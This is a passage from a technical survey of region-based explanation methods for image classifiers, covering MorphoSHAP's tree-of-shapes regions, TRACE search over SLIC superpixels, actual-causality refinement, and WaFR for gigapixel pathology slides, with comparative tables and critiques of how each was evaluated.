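*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses regions that a program can describe in words. It turns the image into a Tree of Shapes. For each brightness level, it finds the connected areas that are darker than that level and those that are at least as bright, then fills any holes in them. Any two of these shapes are either separate or nested, like a clock's dial and the numerals on it. To limit the number of shapes, the method discards a shape if more than half of it overlaps those already chosen.

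Each remaining shape gets one of eight size labels and one of six form labels (elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex). KernelSHAP then estimates each shape's Shapley value, filling removed shapes with grey. The output can be a sentence such as "The prediction is mainly supported by a large complex structure". Because the labels mean the same thing in every image, one can also count how often each kind of shape matters across a whole class.

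When shapes are nested, a pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is visible, so hiding a small circle has no effect while the rectangle around it is shown. If the classifier needs only the circle, revealing either shape is enough, and each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. The heat map partly corrects this by adding the scores of all the shapes that contain a pixel. The circle's pixels then get 1, and the rest of the rectangle's pixels get 1/2.

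The main test covered five data sets and three networks. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, calculated from the reported averages.

| Data set | MorphoSHAP | KernelSHAP with 50 SLIC superpixels | ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.617 |
| Galaxies | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.737 |
| Satellite images | 0.769 | 0.252 | 0.303 |
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 0.632 | 0.553 | 0.615 |
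| Tissue cells | 0.676 | 0.288 | 0.313 |

These differences probably overstate the benefit of shapes. In this test, Prabhakaran and colleagues hid and restored MorphoSHAP's own shapes, using the same grey that KernelSHAP had used to score them. For the other methods, they used each method's own units. A method with a few large units can change the output as much in one step as another does in ten. A fair comparison would give each pixel a score and remove the same number of pixels at each step for every method, as Danese and colleagues did.

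MorphoSHAP was also faster than the SLIC version, taking 0.13 seconds per ImageNet photograph instead of 0.82 with the same limit of 1,024 masks. Many images may have had too few shapes to produce 1,024 different masks, which would explain both the speed and why the test results hardly changed beyond 128 masks.

In one study, 43 people saw only the top-ranked region of an image and guessed the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM and 85.6% with ShapBPT. When they saw the full image and all the heat maps, they preferred MorphoSHAP's in 60.1% of trials. Neither result shows what the classifier used, and the study included no SLIC explanations.

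The shape names are less reliable than the regions. On 493 traffic signs with known shapes, the program found and correctly named the sign's shape 74% of the time overall and 68% of the time for circles. The class-level counts are also inconsistent. For street signs, the figure for rectangles is 46.2% in the appendix's text but 10% in its table.

MorphoSHAP is most promising for images with clear shapes, such as galaxies or overhead views of fields, and for users who want to compare many images. Prabhakaran and colleagues caution that it may work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture, and SLIC is the simpler choice in those cases.

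### Searching for a set of SLIC regions

The methods described so far give every region a score. Sometimes a user only wants a small set of regions that is enough to produce the classifier's answer, and the regions with the highest individual scores may not form the best set. For example, the two halves of a number plate can together be enough to produce the answer even if neither half has any effect on its own.

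Greedy search is a simple way to build such a set. It starts with the region that scores best alone, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region gives the set the highest score. Ranking all 64 regions in an image this way requires evaluating 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets. The search never reconsiders an early choice, so it can miss a pair of regions that score well together but poorly alone.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, proposed two ways to start the search better. Both divide the image into about 64 regions with SLICO. The first, CoPAIR, temporarily merges neighbouring regions into larger groups and tests these groups alone and in pairs. This helps when the segmentation has split the evidence. The second, TRACE, looks directly for the best set of exactly k regions:

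1. Draw a batch of random masks that each show k regions.
2. Run the classifier on them and keep the masks with the highest outputs.
3. Make regions that appear often in those masks more likely in the next batch.
4. Repeat for several rounds and return the best mask found.

In step 3, the target probability for region i is

p_i = (1 − λ) × (share of the best masks that show region i) + λ × k/64

where λ is a small number that keeps every region in play. With k = 8 and λ = 0.1, a region that appears in 75% of the best masks gets a target of 0.69, up from 0.125 at the start. TRACE moves the region's sampling weight part of the way towards that target.

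There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions from 64, so TRACE can't guarantee finding the best set. Gu and colleagues estimate its chance of finding a good set in five rounds of 32 masks. If 0.5% of all masks reach at least 80% of the best possible output, 160 purely random masks have a 55% chance of including one. If each round raises the odds of drawing such a mask by half, the chance rises to 88%. Both percentages are calculated from assumptions about the image, not measured.

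Starting greedy search from TRACE's set raised the average insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 for the image classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 0.841 to 0.848 for ResNet-101. For ResNet-101, it also reduced the number of queries from about 4,080 to 3,730, but the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. TRACE chooses regions by how well they produce the answer when shown alone, so it can miss other evidence that would have to be removed before the classifier stops giving that answer.

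Gu and colleagues also applied TRACE to models that answer questions about pictures. When a model was wrong about whether an object was present, they searched for a set of regions that, shown alone, would lead it to the right answer. They found one in 94% of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96% of 300 cases for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Two methods that use the models' gradients or internal activations succeeded in 68% to 73% of cases.

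TRACE searches for masks that give a high output, and the insertion and correction tests give high scores to such masks. The results prove that sets of regions with a high output exist, but they don't prove that the model relied on those regions when it classified the whole image. The search is worth adding to SLIC when someone needs a compact set of regions that is sufficient for the model's answer. Ordinary LIME needs less computation and is better for comparing the effects of all the regions. TRACE also requires the user to choose k in advance, and its result varies slightly from run to run.

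### Refinement by actual causality

In *Explanations for Occluded Images*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) also looked for a small sufficient set, but without fixing the regions beforehand. They used a definition of cause from the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events. A region counts as a cause of the classifier's answer if hiding it changes the answer, either on its own or after the program has hidden other regions without changing the answer.

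A region's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions the program has to hide before hiding this one changes the classifier's answer. If hiding the region alone changes the answer, k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. In the earlier example of a dog that the classifier recognises from either eye, the program has to hide one eye before hiding the other changes the answer, so each eye has a responsibility of 1/2 instead of a score of zero.

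The method starts with a few large rectangles, calculates how responsible each is for the classification, and divides the important ones further. Four rectangles can be shown or hidden in only 16 combinations, so the method can test them all. It repeats the process with different random starting rectangles and combines the results into a ranking of pixels. It then reveals pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original answer.

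This method of repeated division suits objects that are partly covered or visible in separate pieces, where the evidence is often redundant. It also works if the classifier returns only a label, whereas LIME normally uses the probability. It takes many queries, so SLIC is more efficient when the evidence is in one place.

### Images with billions of pixels

Very large images need coarse-to-fine refinement. A microscope slide can be 100,000 pixels wide. If it were divided into 50 superpixels, each would be about 14,000 pixels across, far too large to locate a small tumour, while small superpixels would number in the millions.

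On images larger than the network's normal input, WaFR searches for influential areas before it fits a regression. It divides the image into 16 squares and replaces one at a time with a coarse mosaic of its own average colours. If a square's effect is more than 25% of the largest effect at that level, WaFR divides it into quarters and repeats the test on them. Finally, it ranks the undivided areas using 127 random masks.

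If the search divides at most k squares at each of ℓ levels, it needs at most 17 + 4kℓ queries. Going from an image 8,192 pixels wide to squares 8 pixels wide takes eight levels, so with k = 1 the search needs at most 49 queries, or 176 with the random masks. Testing every 8-pixel square separately would take more than a million queries. On artificial images of this size with one known target, WaFR used 188 to 222 queries on average, and its top-ranked pixel was nearly always inside the target.

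Danese and colleagues then explained a tumour classifier on slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels. The smallest region was one 224-pixel patch, the unit that the classifier processes. They measured how often a random tumour patch ranked above a random nearby patch without tumour.

| | Tumour patch ranked higher | Time on one slide |
|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 94.9% | 6.3 seconds |
| h-Shap, which scores quarters with Shapley values | 92.2% | 255 seconds |
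| KernelSHAP | 77.8% | 80 seconds |
| LIME | 74.4% | 6,390 seconds |
| Hiding one square at a time | 62.5% | 0.6 seconds |

The difference between WaFR and h-Shap was not statistically significant, so WaFR's clear advantage over h-Shap is speed. ShapBPT would have needed an estimated 1.8 terabytes of memory. These percentages measure agreement with tumour outlines, which may differ from what the classifier used.

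The search can miss redundant evidence. If a slide has two tumours and either is enough for the diagnosis, hiding one changes little, and WaFR may divide neither. Refinement by actual causality would hide one tumour and then test the other, but this takes more computation. WaFR also needs more computation when evidence is spread over the whole slide, because it has to divide many squares.

WaFR is a better choice than SLIC for slides and other very large images when only the classifier's outputs are available. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, located the tumours better than WaFR in the same experiment.
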